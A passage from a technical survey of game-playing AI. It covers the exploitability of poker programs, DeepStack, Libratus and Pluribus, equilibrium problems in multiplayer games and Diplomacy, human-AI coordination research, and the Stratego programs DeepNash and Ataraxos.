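$$0.6 \times 100 + 0.4 \times (0.3 \times 200 - 0.7 \times 100) = 56$$

so it bets. As with the attackers that Timbers and colleagues trained, its average winnings are a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

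Lisý and Bowling tested four competition programs. The highest lower bounds on their exploitability were 5,062 mbb per hand for the 2013 version of Hyperborean, 4,789 for the 2014 version, 4,020 for Slumbot and 3,302 for Act1. Slumbot and Act1 had come second and third in the 2016 competition. All four would have lost less than a quarter as much by folding every hand. The 2016 winner, Baby Tartanian8, was not tested because its creators could not support a test before the deadline. Lisý and Bowling expected it to be highly exploitable too, because its creators had simplified its policy to save disk space.

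Most of the programs' losses came from treating different hands as identical. Local best response won thousands of mbb per hand using only folds, calls, pot-sized bets and all-in bets, all of which the programs had probably considered in training. It often won much less when it could bet from the first round, because it bet too early and the program folded before putting many chips in the pot.

Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that distinguished every hand but used only those few bet sizes. When local best response was limited to the same bets, it lost 536 mbb per hand to the program. A full best response with those bets would have won 90 mbb per hand, so the program had nearly solved its small game. But it rounded other bets to the sizes it used, which made it easy to beat. When local best response could use 56 different actions in the last two rounds, it won 2,403 mbb per hand.

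These figures assume an opponent who knows the program's full policy, which no human player does. A person at the table would have to infer it from the hands the program shows, and might never see enough of them to find its worst mistakes. The results still show that these programs were not close to perfect. Their losses to one another had been small, but those matches only tested them against programs that shared many of the same simplifications.

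### DeepStack plans each decision afresh

DeepStack, from researchers in Alberta and Prague, solves a small game each time it has to act, starting from the actual pot, shared cards and bets. It plays one action from the solution and discards the rest. This avoids both rounding bets and storing a complete policy.

To do this safely, DeepStack needs its own range, which is the probability that it would hold each pair of cards given how it has played. It also needs a value for each hand the opponent might have, which limits how much the opponent can win with that hand from here on. Suppose DeepStack's earlier calculation held the opponent to 300 chips with two aces. If the new solution allowed 400, an opponent who foresaw this could play aces differently earlier to reach this point. DeepStack therefore solves a modified game in which the opponent, with each hand, can either play on or take the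 earlier value. This pushes the new policy to give the opponent no more with any hand than before, without assuming anything about which hands the opponent actually plays.

Solving to the end of the game would take too long in the early rounds, so DeepStack usually stops at the end of the current betting round and uses a neural network to estimate the value of the remaining play. AlphaGo's value network could assign a single number to a position, but a poker position with the same cards and pot may be good or bad depending on both players' ranges. DeepStack's network therefore takes the ranges as input and gives a value for every hand each player might hold. CFR changes the ranges at each step, so the program has to run the network again each time.

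The researchers trained the network on random situations, without any human games. They first solved 10 million situations with four shared cards, which took more than 175 years of processor time. They then used the network to help solve a million situations with three shared cards. During play, DeepStack's calculations include only a few bet sizes for itself and for future moves, so each calculation covers about ten million decision points and takes less than five seconds on one consumer graphics card. Moravčík and colleagues proved that the method approaches an equilibrium as the network's errors shrink and the number of CFR steps grows, but this guarantee does not hold when the calculations include only a few bet sizes.

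In November and December 2016, 33 professionals from 17 countries played 44,852 hands online against DeepStack. DeepStack won an average of 492 mbb per hand, with a margin of error of 220. The researchers then applied AIVAT, a method that uses DeepStack's value estimates to subtract the effects of lucky cards and of DeepStack's own random choices. This gave an estimate of 486 mbb per hand, with a margin of 40. AIVAT reduced the standard deviation by 85%, giving the same precision as about 44 times as many hands. The professionals lost nearly two thirds as much as they would have by folding every hand.

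The average includes some players who did very badly and many who soon stopped. Only 11 completed the requested 3,000 hands. DeepStack beat them by an average of 394 mbb per hand, and its margin was statistically significant against ten of them. The best of the 11 lost about 70 mbb per hand, with a margin of error of 119. The match is strong evidence that DeepStack was better than this group as a whole, but it gives little indication of how DeepStack would do against the best specialists.

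DeepStack did far better against local best response than the earlier programs, beating it in all four settings by between 383 and 775 mbb per hand. Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge that a more sophisticated search might still find weaknesses. Lisý and Bowling's results support this caution, since their method also lost heavily to a program that a full best response would have beaten. DeepStack's result shows only that it doesn't have the obvious flaws of the older programs.

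### Libratus and its three parts

In January 2017 Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, played against four of the world's best heads-up no-limit specialists. Unlike DeepStack, it began with a stored policy for the whole game, which Brown and Sandholm call the blueprint in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*. Libratus computed the blueprint by playing against itself with a form of CFR that samples parts of the game and often skips actions with very negative regret. The blueprint distinguishes every hand in the first two betting rounds, but in the last round it sorts 2.4 billion possible combinations of cards into 1.25 million groups.

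This crude treatment has a limited effect because the second part of Libratus takes over by the third round at the latest. It solves the rest of the hand in more detail and without grouping any cards. In this calculation, as in DeepStack's, the opponent can take an earlier value for each hand, which Libratus estimates from the blueprint. When an opponent makes a bet that the calculation left out, Libratus adds the bet and solves again instead of rounding it.

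Brown and Sandholm measured the benefit in smaller versions of poker, where exploitability can be computed. In one, adding solutions for missing bets cut exploitability from 1,465 to 119 mbb per hand. They also tested a program that assumes the opponent has followed the blueprint so far, and therefore solves the last round without offering earlier values. This cut exploitability from 91 to 6 in one game but raised it from 41 to 397 in another. Offering the earlier values cut it by more than a factor of four in all three games they tried.

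The third part repaired the blueprint overnight. In the first two rounds, Libratus usually still rounded bets, so the professionals could look for sizes that it handled badly. Each day it recorded which first-round bet sizes the four used most and how far these were from the sizes in the blueprint. It then computed responses to three of them and added those that were ready by morning. The professionals' bets only guided the choice of sizes, and the new responses were approximate equilibrium play that would work against anyone. Brown and Sandholm stress that the method was mostly not an attempt to exploit the four players.

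Matches against Baby Tartanian8, the 2016 champion, suggest that most of Libratus's lead came from search during play. Its precomputed blueprint alone was about as strong as Baby Tartanian8, losing by 8 mbb per hand, a difference that luck could explain. When Libratus also solved each hand during play, it won by 63 mbb per hand, with a margin of error of 28.

### The match and the overbets

The four professionals, Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McCauley and Jimmy Chou, played 120,000 hands in 20 days. They split a $200,000 prize based partly on how well each did compared with the other three. Libratus beat them by 147 mbb per hand overall and finished ahead of each of them. Brown and Sandholm report a statistical significance of 99.98%, which implies a margin of error of roughly 80 mbb. The calculation treats the hands as independent, which is only approximately true because both sides adapted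 during the match. A bias from this would have to be very large to change who won.

In *Libratus*, Brown and Sandholm describe their program as the only one so far to have beaten top professionals at this game, which leaves out DeepStack. They object that DeepStack's opponents were not specialists in the two-player game and that nobody had shown it could beat earlier leading programs. Both objections are fair. DeepStack won by a larger margin, but the two programs faced different people, so this doesn't overcome either objection. Libratus has the stronger claim to have beaten the best human players. But Brown and Sandholm's exploitability figures all come from smaller games, so they don't show that Libratus is harder to exploit than DeepStack.

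The professionals had an unusual opportunity to find weaknesses in Libratus. Dharna and colleagues quote Brown as saying that the players received a log every evening of the cards Libratus had held in each hand, whereas a poker player normally sees perhaps a third of an opponent's hands. The four experts had this information for nearly three weeks and still lost heavily. However, they had far less information than local best response uses, and they had to find patterns in a program that was changing overnight.

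Libratus also needed much more hardware during play than DeepStack, partly because it always solved to the end of the hand. According to the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *CMU Group Describes “Superhuman” Poker AI in Science* (2017), it used the center's Bridges supercomputer both to compute its policy and to play. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) presents a method that stops earlier and beats previous leading programs with orders of magnitude less computation. All these methods keep track of every hand a player might hold, which is feasible with the 1,326 pairs of cards in hold'em but not with the possible arrangements of hidden pieces in Stratego.

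The size of some of Libratus's bets surprised the professionals most. Brown recalls that people usually bet between a quarter of the pot and the whole pot, and occasionally one and a half times the pot. Libratus bet between a tenth of the pot and 20 times the pot (Sandholm and Brown, 2017, *Science AMA Series*). Sometimes a player with the second-best possible hand spent five minutes deciding whether to call one of the very large bets.

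Ann's choice against Ben helps explain why such overbets can work. If she bets 2,000 chips into the pot of 100, Ben must put in 2,000 to win 2,100, so nearly half her bets (49%) can be bluffs. He should call only one time in 21. Her average winnings rise from 75 chips to about 98, almost the whole pot. This depends on her knowing that her good hands can't lose. With a hand that is good but beatable, a huge bet mostly makes worse hands fold and gets called by better ones.

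Strong players had avoided overbets because they associated them with bad players who put in all their chips for no reason. After the match, the professionals told Brown they would use overbets more. Pluribus, the six-player successor to Libratus, also made them, and Brown says they have since become much more common in high-stakes poker.

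## Six-player poker and games with more than two sides

Cepheus, DeepStack and Libratus were all designed to approximate an equilibrium, because an equilibrium policy can't lose on average in a two-player zero-sum game. This guarantee doesn't hold with three or more players, even if the game is zero-sum. Self-play has nevertheless produced a program that beats professionals at six-player poker. In games that depend more on cooperation, programs trained only against themselves have played badly with people.

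### Three lemonade stands

Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, use the Lemonade Stand Game to illustrate the problem. In the simple rules given by *Let's Read*, an online summary of their paper, three sellers each choose, at the same time, one of twelve places around an island, numbered like the hours on a clock. Every customer goes to the nearest stand.

If customers spread out evenly along the beach, each seller serves half of the gap on each side. Stands at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock are in equilibrium, since each serves a third of the beach and nobody gains by moving alone. Stands at 2, 6 and 10 are also in equilibrium. Suppose Ann and Carl plan on 12, 4 and 8 and set up at 12 and 4, while Ben plans on 2, 6 and 10 and sets up at 2. All three have played their part of an equilibrium, but Ben is between the other two and serves only a sixth of the beach. He could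 double his share by moving to the empty side of the island. This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where combining one player's strategy from one equilibrium with the other player's strategy from another always gives an equilibrium.

A player who follows an equilibrium policy can lose even when everyone has the same equilibrium in mind. Suppose Ann is at 12 o'clock on a circular beach, Ben at 4 and Carl at 8, and Carl moves to 5. Carl still serves a third of the beach, but Ben's share falls from 33% to 21% and Ann's rises to 46%. In a two-player zero-sum game, an opponent can't hurt a player this way, because the opponent would have to gain what the player lost, and nobody can gain by leaving an equilibrium alone. With three players, Carl can hurt Ben without gaining anything, because Ben's loss goes to Ann.

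Equilibria are also harder to find. No known method efficiently finds an equilibrium in every two-player game that isn't zero-sum. Three-player zero-sum games are at least as hard, because any two-player game can be made into one by adding a player who makes no decisions and receives minus the total of the other two scores. The two original players can still have interests in common.

Counterfactual regret minimisation, the method behind the two-player poker programs, is not guaranteed to approach an equilibrium in games with more than two players. Brown and Sandholm gave up equilibrium as the goal and aimed for a program that consistently beats strong players.

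### How Pluribus plays

Brown and Sandholm's program, Pluribus, first computed a blueprint strategy for six-player no-limit hold'em by playing against copies of itself, without any human games. This took eight days on one 64-core server, or 12,400 core hours, and they put the cost at about $144. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019), Libratus had needed around 15 million core hours.

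Pluribus relies on the blueprint for most of the first betting round and searches from the second round on. Libratus always searched to the end of the hand, but each additional player greatly increases the computation this takes. If more than two players reach the second round, Pluribus stops its search at the start of the third round at the latest. Brown and Sandholm estimate that stopping early cut computation and memory by a factor of at least 100,000.

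A search that stops early needs values for the positions where it stops, and in games with hidden information these values depend on what the players do next. Suppose Ann secretly chooses rock, paper or scissors before Ben replies, and her program looks only one move ahead. If its values are based on Ben playing each throw a third of the time, every throw is worth 0, so always playing rock seems as good as any other strategy. But Ben could then beat her every time by always playing paper.

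Pluribus therefore lets every player still in the hand, including itself, choose among four ways of continuing after the search stops. One is the blueprint, and the other three are versions of it that each fold, call or raise more often. If the blueprint folds 20% of the time, calls 50% and raises 30%, the version that folds more multiplies the 20% by five and rescales all three to total 100%, which gives about 56%, 28% and 17%. A policy that works against only one continuation, like always playing rock, then does badly in the search.

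Pluribus also estimates which cards the other players hold by assuming that they have played as it would have, a shortcut that Libratus avoided. A similar assumption had backfired in one of the small games used to test Libratus, but Brown and Sandholm say in the supplement to the Pluribus paper that the shortcut usually works better in practice and makes the search about four times faster. Pluribus reduces the risk by always solving again from the start of the betting round, so the calculation allows for opponents who have played differently since then.

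Pluribus needs 28 processor cores during play, compared with 1,400 for Libratus. Pluribus does not adapt to its opponents, so it would play the same policy against a champion as against someone who raised every hand.

### Two tests against professionals

Brown and Sandholm first tested one copy of Pluribus against five professionals at a time, drawn each day from a group of 13 who had each won more than $1 million at poker. They played 10,000 hands over 12 days, and the professionals shared $50,000 according to their results. Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson, both winners of several major titles, then each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus. The copies could not collude against them, because Pluribus has no information about who its opponents are.

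| Test | Pluribus's winnings (mbb per hand) | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five professionals, one Pluribus | 47.7 | 25.0 | 0.028 |
| One professional, five copies | 32.7 | 14.9 | 0.014 |
| – against Elias | 40.2 | 21.9 | 0.033 |
| – against Ferguson | 25.2 | 20.2 | 0.106 |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this good if Pluribus only broke even on average.

These figures use AIVAT, the method that removed much of the luck from DeepStack's match. Suppose Pluribus chooses at random between betting and checking, each half the time, and values the bet at 100 chips and the check at 20. The average is 60, so AIVAT subtracts 40 chips from the result when Pluribus bets and adds 40 when it checks. These corrections cancel out on average, so they don't bias the result even if the values are wrong. AIVAT corrects for the deal in the same way, but not for the professionals'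 decisions, because nobody knows how likely they were to act differently.

In six-player poker, AIVAT reduced the variance of the results about ninefold, which cut the standard error to about a third. Without it, the standard error in the first test would have been about 75, too large to distinguish a win of 48 from luck.

Even with AIVAT, the first test is not conclusive. Its p-value of 0.028 counts only chance results in Pluribus's favour. Counting equally large losses as well doubles it to 0.056, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 97 mbb per hand. Brown and Sandholm left out 13 hands played beyond the planned 10,000, which would have raised the average from 47.7 to 50.9. The two tests together are much stronger evidence, because combined results this good would occur only about once in 500 tries if Pluribus's true average were zero in both.

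But a program can win money at a six-player table without being the best player there. When Pluribus wins 48 mbb per hand, its five opponents lose an average of less than 10 each, and some of them may have won more than Pluribus did. The professional who played the most hands won 142 mbb per hand, but the standard error of 86 is too large to rank that player above Pluribus, and Brown and Sandholm warn against drawing conclusions about any individual. "Superhuman" is justified if it means better than a table of elite professionals on average. The tests don't show that Pluribus was better than each of them, and 10,000 hands gave the group much less time to look for weaknesses than the 120,000 hands against Libratus.

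Pluribus probably did well despite having no guarantee because poker players have little reason to cooperate. The rules forbid collusion, and good players fold most hands early, so many pots come down to two people. A commenter on *Let's Read* argued similarly that near-equilibrium play makes money in poker because players don't cooperate much.

### Diplomacy without negotiation

Cooperation matters far more in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. A player wins by controlling 18 of them. If the game ends in a draw, each player's score is the square of their number of centres, divided by the sum of everyone's squares. Three survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centres would score 66%, 23% and 11%. The scores always add up to 100%, so the game is zero-sum, and equally strong players average 14.3%. But it's hard to win without help, since one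 player's unit can support another player's attack. All players reveal their orders at once, and in the no-press version they can't talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA to play this version entirely by self-play. The training loop resembles AlphaZero's, but because the players move simultaneously, DORA computes an approximate equilibrium for the current turn instead of running a tree search.

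DORA was superhuman in a two-player variant of Diplomacy, France against Austria. It scored 78% against top players over 26 games, after a correction for luck, and won all 13 of its games as Austria. A program trained specifically to exploit it still won about 90% of the time.

In the seven-player game, DORA's results depended on the other players. The table shows the results when one copy of a program played six copies of another. SearchBot is an earlier program that learned from human games and looks one turn ahead. The "human-started" program trained by a method similar to DORA's, but it began with networks that had learned from human games and kept using the moves those networks proposed.

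| Single player | Six opponents | Single player's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% |
| Human-started program | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-started program | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA beat outsiders decisively when copies of it filled the other seats, but it did worse than average when it played among human-like players. It also could not cooperate with a second DORA that differed only in the random numbers used in training.

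As with the lemonade stands, this is probably because the game has many incompatible equilibria. Suppose two allies can take either a northern or a southern province if one attacks and the other supports the attack. The support works only if it matches the attack exactly. Programs that train together can settle on always attacking the northern province, and then neither gains by changing alone. They could equally well have settled on the southern one. A program that has learned to attack the northern province will fail to coordinate with partners who choose the southern one, however well it plays otherwise.

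### Staying close to human play

Starting from human games helps, but further self-play can still lead a program away from human conventions. To prevent this, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, added a penalty for departing from human play. Each player in training maximises

$$u(\pi) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$$

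Here $u(\pi)$ is the expected result of the policy $\pi$, $\tau$ is a policy that imitates people, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $\pi$ departs from $\tau$. The constant $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. If an action $a$ has the expected result $Q(a)$, the best policy is

$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

Suppose people choose action A 90% of the time and B 10%, but B scores 5 percentage points more. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the program chooses B about 15% of the time, so it plays much as people do. With $\lambda = 0.01$, it chooses B 94% of the time. The penalty becomes very large for actions that people almost never choose, so the program can correct human mistakes without developing its own conventions.

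The resulting program, Diplodocus, models the other players as having a range of values of $\lambda$ and uses a low value for its own moves. It therefore plans for opponents who play like people to varying degrees, and chooses its own moves to do better than they do.

Bakhtin and colleagues then held a 200-game tournament with 62 human players, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one program, and nobody knew which player was the program. Four programs played 50 games each. Two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26%. They ranked first and third by Elo among the 43 participants who played at least five games. DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd.

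The standard error for each version of Diplodocus was 4 percentage points, and the best-ranked human averaged 25%, so Bakhtin and colleagues don't claim to have shown that Diplodocus is better than the best people. But the gap between Diplodocus and DORA is large. Three expert players also judged the games without knowing which program was which, and all of them picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest. Each also named a version of Diplodocus as the program they would most like to cooperate with.

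In the full game of Diplomacy, players negotiate in private messages between moves. A program needs human data to learn this, because a language it invented in self-play would almost certainly not be English. Meta AI built Cicero for this version of the game. Cicero combines a planner with a language model of 2.7 billion parameters, which was trained first on internet text and then on more than 40,000 human games. The planner uses the board and the conversation so far to predict how the other players will act, and chooses a plan. The language model then writes messages that fit the plan.

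*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* (2022) reports that Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. This was a strong result against the league's players, but it is rightly called "human-level" because a place in the top 10% doesn't put Cicero above the best human players.

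### When a partner makes a mistake

A program can also fail with just one other player if the two share a goal. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compares two small games. In the zero-sum game, the program picks the branch where it will get 3 points against the best reply, and it gets 7 when the human blunders. In the game with a shared score, the program picks a branch that gives both players 8 if the human replies correctly, but the human blunders and both get 1.

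In a two-player zero-sum game, self-play doesn't need to account for how people behave, because an opponent's mistakes can't hurt a player who follows an equilibrium policy. Outside such games, good results depend on what the other players do, and self-play alone can't reveal which conventions people use. Bakhtin and colleagues note that unlimited computing power would not change this. Pluribus shows that self-play can still succeed without a guarantee, but its game involved little cooperation.

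Carroll and colleagues tested the idea in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks in one kitchen put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and serve it for a shared reward. They recorded about 16 games played by pairs of people in each of five kitchens and trained two models to imitate the players, each on a separate half of the data. They used one model as a training partner for a program and the other as a stand-in for a person in tests.

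Programs trained by self-play played very well with copies of themselves but much worse with the stand-in for a human. With the stand-in, they struggled to match a program that only imitated people, while the program trained with a human model did far better. That program also did better with real people in most kitchens, though by a smaller margin, perhaps because the simple human model predicted their behaviour poorly.

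### Varied partners instead of human data

Later work suggests that in small games a variety of artificial partners can partly replace human data. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained a program with partners that deliberately follow different conventions. With 25 human users in one kitchen, the program scored above the 3.25 that people averaged with an expert human partner (p = 0.045).

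But the partners have to differ in their goals as well as their conventions. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup is the most efficient choice, so every partner that self-play produces makes onion soup. A person who dislikes onions may decide to cook tomato soup instead, and the program then spoils the plan. Training for the highest score will never produce a partner with that person's goal.

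Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied the kitchens as well as the partners. Earlier researchers had found that self-play across many kitchens helps a program work with people. Zhang and colleagues found that such programs still form private conventions. When holding an onion just below a pot, some usually moved left, while others usually moved up or used the pot. In a simpler game, where two players must meet at the same goal, these programs scored about half as much as the new method when both the partner and the goal locations were unfamiliar.

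The new method first trains a group of such programs, then trains another program to work with all of them across many kitchens. This program also learns to predict what will happen next, which requires it to anticipate its partner's moves. Zhang and colleagues tested it with 73 people in two kitchens it had not trained in. It outscored five earlier methods, even though four of them had trained in those kitchens, and participants rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating. However, these were short games with a simple shared goal, and the method has not yet been tested on anything as complicated as Diplomacy.

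## Stratego: DeepNash and Ataraxos

Stratego is also a two-player zero-sum game, but it has far more hidden information than poker. DeepMind's program DeepNash reached a high level in 2022, after training that cost an estimated millions of dollars, but the best human players could still beat it. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025; published in Nature in October 2026) presents Ataraxos, which beat the most successful player in the game's history after training that cost less than $8,000.

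### Forty hidden pieces

Each player arranges 40 pieces on the nearest four rows of a 10×10 board. The opponent sees where the pieces stand but not what they are. Players take turns moving one piece, usually by a single square. If it lands on an enemy piece, both players see what the two pieces are, and the lower-ranking one leaves the board. Bombs and the Flag can't move, and whoever captures the enemy Flag wins.

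As in poker, predictable play gives information away. A player who moved only valuable pieces away from threats would show the opponent which pieces to attack, so good players sometimes advance a weak piece as though it were strong.

The 40 pieces include eight identical Scouts, six Bombs and several other sets of identical pieces, so the number of different arrangements is

$$\frac{40!}{8!\,6!\,5!\,(4!)^3\,3!\,2!} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{33}$$

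DeepStack and Libratus can list all 1,326 pairs of cards in hold'em when they search. A list of Stratego arrangements, at one byte each, would take more than $10^{20}$ times the 11 terabytes that Cepheus needed for limit hold'em. Gabriele Farina, who worked on Ataraxos, describes the problem in Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026) as an explosion of possible universes.

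### Why self-play can go in circles

A program can avoid such lists by training a network to output a policy from only what one player can see. But ordinary self-play, which keeps shifting probability towards whatever has been winning, may never settle on one policy. In the poker example, Ann could keep alternating between bluffing too often and too rarely as Ben adapts.

Averaging the policies from all rounds, as counterfactual regret minimisation does, is awkward with large neural networks, so Ataraxos damps the cycle instead. Its update, a form of magnetic mirror descent, chooses the new policy as

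$$\pi_{\text{new}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a)\,q(a) - \alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\rho) - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}})\Big]$$

Here $\pi(a)$ is the probability of move $a$, and $q(a)$ is the move's estimated value, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one policy differs from another, as it did for the Diplomacy program Diplodocus. The first penalty, called regularisation, pulls the policy towards a fixed reference policy $\rho$. For Ataraxos's moves, $\rho$ picks a movable piece at random and then one of its legal moves at random. The second penalty keeps the new policy close to the current one, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, so a larger $\beta$ means smaller updates.

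Rock-paper-scissors shows why the two penalties have to match. Suppose a program trains against itself and its policy is slightly off the equilibrium of one third for each throw. If $\rho$ is also one third for each, every update multiplies the distance from equilibrium by about

$$\frac{\sqrt{1+1/(3\beta^2)}}{1+\alpha/\beta}$$

With no regularisation ($\alpha = 0$) and $\beta = 2$, the distance grows by 4% per update, and the policy spirals outwards. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the distance shrinks by 5% per update. If $\alpha$ then drops to 0.05 while $\beta$ stays at 2, the policy spirals outwards again. Raising $\beta$ to 10 makes the distance shrink, but only by 0.3% per update.

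Weaker regularisation therefore requires smaller updates. In rock-paper-scissors the program could keep the regularisation strong, because random play is the equilibrium. In Stratego random play is terrible, so the regularisation towards it has to weaken. Starting with weak regularisation and tiny updates would make learning far too slow, so Ataraxos starts with strong regularisation and large updates, then reduces both.

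### DeepNash plays without search

DeepNash also damps its self-play, using Regularized Nash Dynamics. Physics Today describes this method as a repeated cycle of three steps. The first step adds a penalty to the game for departing from a reference policy. The program then trains until its play in this altered game settles, and the resulting policy becomes the reference for the next cycle. The penalty never has to shrink, because the reference policy improves.

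Google DeepMind (2022) thought tree search could not scale to Stratego, so DeepNash chooses its moves with a trained network, without looking ahead. In April 2022 it won 42 of 50 games on Gravon, a Stratego website. DeepMind reported that this put it among the top three players in the site's history.

Sokota and colleagues think this record overstates DeepNash's strength. Most strong players had already left Gravon, whose final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people. DeepNash's opponents also didn't know they were playing a program with a fixed policy, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses they could exploit repeatedly. Sokota and colleagues have a stake in the comparison because they built the rival program, but later results support their view. In demonstration games at the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who faced it beat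 it.

### Learning to set up and to move

Ataraxos uses one network to set up its pieces and another to choose moves. The setup network places the 40 pieces one at a time, giving a probability for each type of piece based on those already placed. The move network receives the board as one player sees it, along with the last 32 moves and which pieces have threatened or fled from others. It outputs a probability for every legal move and estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss.

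The two networks learn together from a random start, without any human games. The setup network supplies the starting positions, and the results of the games train both networks. When the researchers replaced learned setups with random ones, the move network became much weaker, partly because it learned to predict the wrong locations for the opponent's pieces.

Training took about 42,000 rounds and 163 million finished games. For the move network, $\alpha$ fell from 0.05 to about 0.002. The learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the network's weights, fell by a factor of 20. When Sokota and colleagues reduced the regularisation too quickly, the program improved fast at first but then lost the variety in its play, stopped learning and often became easy to exploit. When they reduced it too slowly, its play remained underdeveloped.

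They also made each training round about 2.5 times faster by training the move network on at most a quarter of the round's moves. They kept those with the largest advantage, meaning the moves that turned out much better or much worse than the network had predicted. This also made the program learn more from each game, though they can't yet explain why.

### Guessing the pieces and updating once more

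After self-play, the researchers trained a third network to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. This belief network learned from games between copies of Ataraxos, where the identities of the hidden pieces are available. It predicts the pieces one by one, taking its earlier predictions into account. Suppose two pieces remain hidden, a Scout and the Marshal, the highest-ranking piece. A network that predicted each square separately would sometimes put the Marshal on both, whereas the belief network can learn that if it has predicted the Marshal for the first, the second has to be the Scout.

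Before each move, Ataraxos searches as follows:

1. The belief network generates a sample of possible arrangements. With 25 legal moves, it generates about 40.
2. For each arrangement, the program tries every legal move and lets the move network play both sides until 40 moves have been made in total.
3. It averages the move network's evaluations of the positions it reaches, which gives a value for each legal move.
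4. It puts these values into the update formula, as though they came from training, and picks a move at random from the resulting policy.

The search is therefore one more training update that applies only to the current decision. In the simulations, each side gets only the information a real player would have, so the program doesn't plan as if it could see the hidden pieces. It also doesn't try to model the human opponent, because the belief network estimates which pieces another copy of Ataraxos would have.

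Ataraxos searches with $\alpha = 0.002$ and $\beta = 0.02$. Suppose the move network plays A 70% of the time and B 30%, the reference policy treats them equally, and the search values A at 0.10 and B at 0.13. The update makes B about

$$\left(\frac{0.3}{0.7}\right)^{0.02/0.022} e^{0.03/0.022} \approx 1.8$$

times as likely as A, so its probability rises from 30% to 64%. If $\beta$ were 0, Ataraxos would play B practically every time, even though B improves the expected score by only 1.5 percentage points.

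That would be a serious mistake, as the researchers found when they changed one part of the search at a time.

| Version | Elo rating | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Move network without search | 2,095 | 2,091–2,100 |
| Full search | 2,218 | 2,177–2,266 |
| Search with cruder guesses about hidden pieces | 2,148 | 2,108–2,188 |
| Search with $\beta = 0$ | 1,733 | 1,701–1,761 |

With $\beta = 0$, Ataraxos played much worse with search than without it. Sokota and colleagues explain that the search then exploits quirks of the move network that other opponents don't share. Pluribus avoids a similar problem by letting its simulated opponents choose among several ways of continuing.

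The "cruder guesses" come from assuming that the opponent arranged and moved the pieces at random. The belief network seems to do better, but the two ranges overlap slightly. Full search adds about 120 points, far less than the 2,000 or so that search added to AlphaGo Zero. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since randomness in Stratego can make differences in skill look smaller. Still, one reason to expect a smaller gain is that Ataraxos's search imitates a single update and extra computing time can improve it only up to a point.

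Zhang and Sandholm (2026) present Obscuro as the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess, a variant in which players see only part of the board. Obscuro takes another approach to search, and Sokota and colleagues suggest that ideas from it could help Ataraxos make use of more computing time.

### The match with Pim Niemeijer

Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* dates the main test to July 2025. Ataraxos played 20 online games against Pim Niemeijer of the Netherlands, a four-time world champion who had ranked first for more than 600 weeks. Each player had 15 minutes per game plus three seconds per move. Ataraxos averaged 1.26 seconds per move on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU.

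The games were spread over three weeks so that Niemeijer could rest and prepare. He knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, so he could keep using any weakness he found. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion who had worked on DeepNash, considered this a large handicap for the program. Niemeijer received $1,000, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw.

Ataraxos won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4, a score of 85%. If Ataraxos and Niemeijer had been equally strong, the chance of Ataraxos winning at least 15 of the 16 decisive games would have been about 1 in 3,900. The 95% range for Ataraxos's true score is roughly 73% to 97%. Both calculations treat the games as independent, which they weren't, because Niemeijer changed his play from game to game. The match is strong evidence that Ataraxos was better than Niemeijer, but it shows only roughly by how much. All 20 games are public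 in AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*.

Attendees at the world championship in August 2025 could play against Ataraxos, which won 38 of 40 games and lost 2. Infobae gives the score as 39–2 and describes the opponents as top-level players, but Sokota and colleagues mention a range of players and styles. These games make it less likely that Ataraxos beat Niemeijer only because its style worked well against him, but they are not a second test against elite players.

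Players noticed that Ataraxos often puts its Flag in a back corner, which people consider hard to defend, and its strong pieces near the front. Its moves reveal less about its pieces than human moves do. It uses some bluffs less often than people do, and it uses others that people consider too risky. When it is behind, it stalls and harasses its opponent in ways that some find rude. One would expect several of these habits from a program that maximises its expected result and has no reputation to protect. Players also said that Ataraxos seemed unnaturally lucky, as if it always had the right piece in the right place.

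### A few thousand dollars instead of a few million

Sokota and colleagues estimated DeepNash's training cost from the published hardware details, the training time as DeepNash's corresponding author remembered it, and 2025 rental prices.

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
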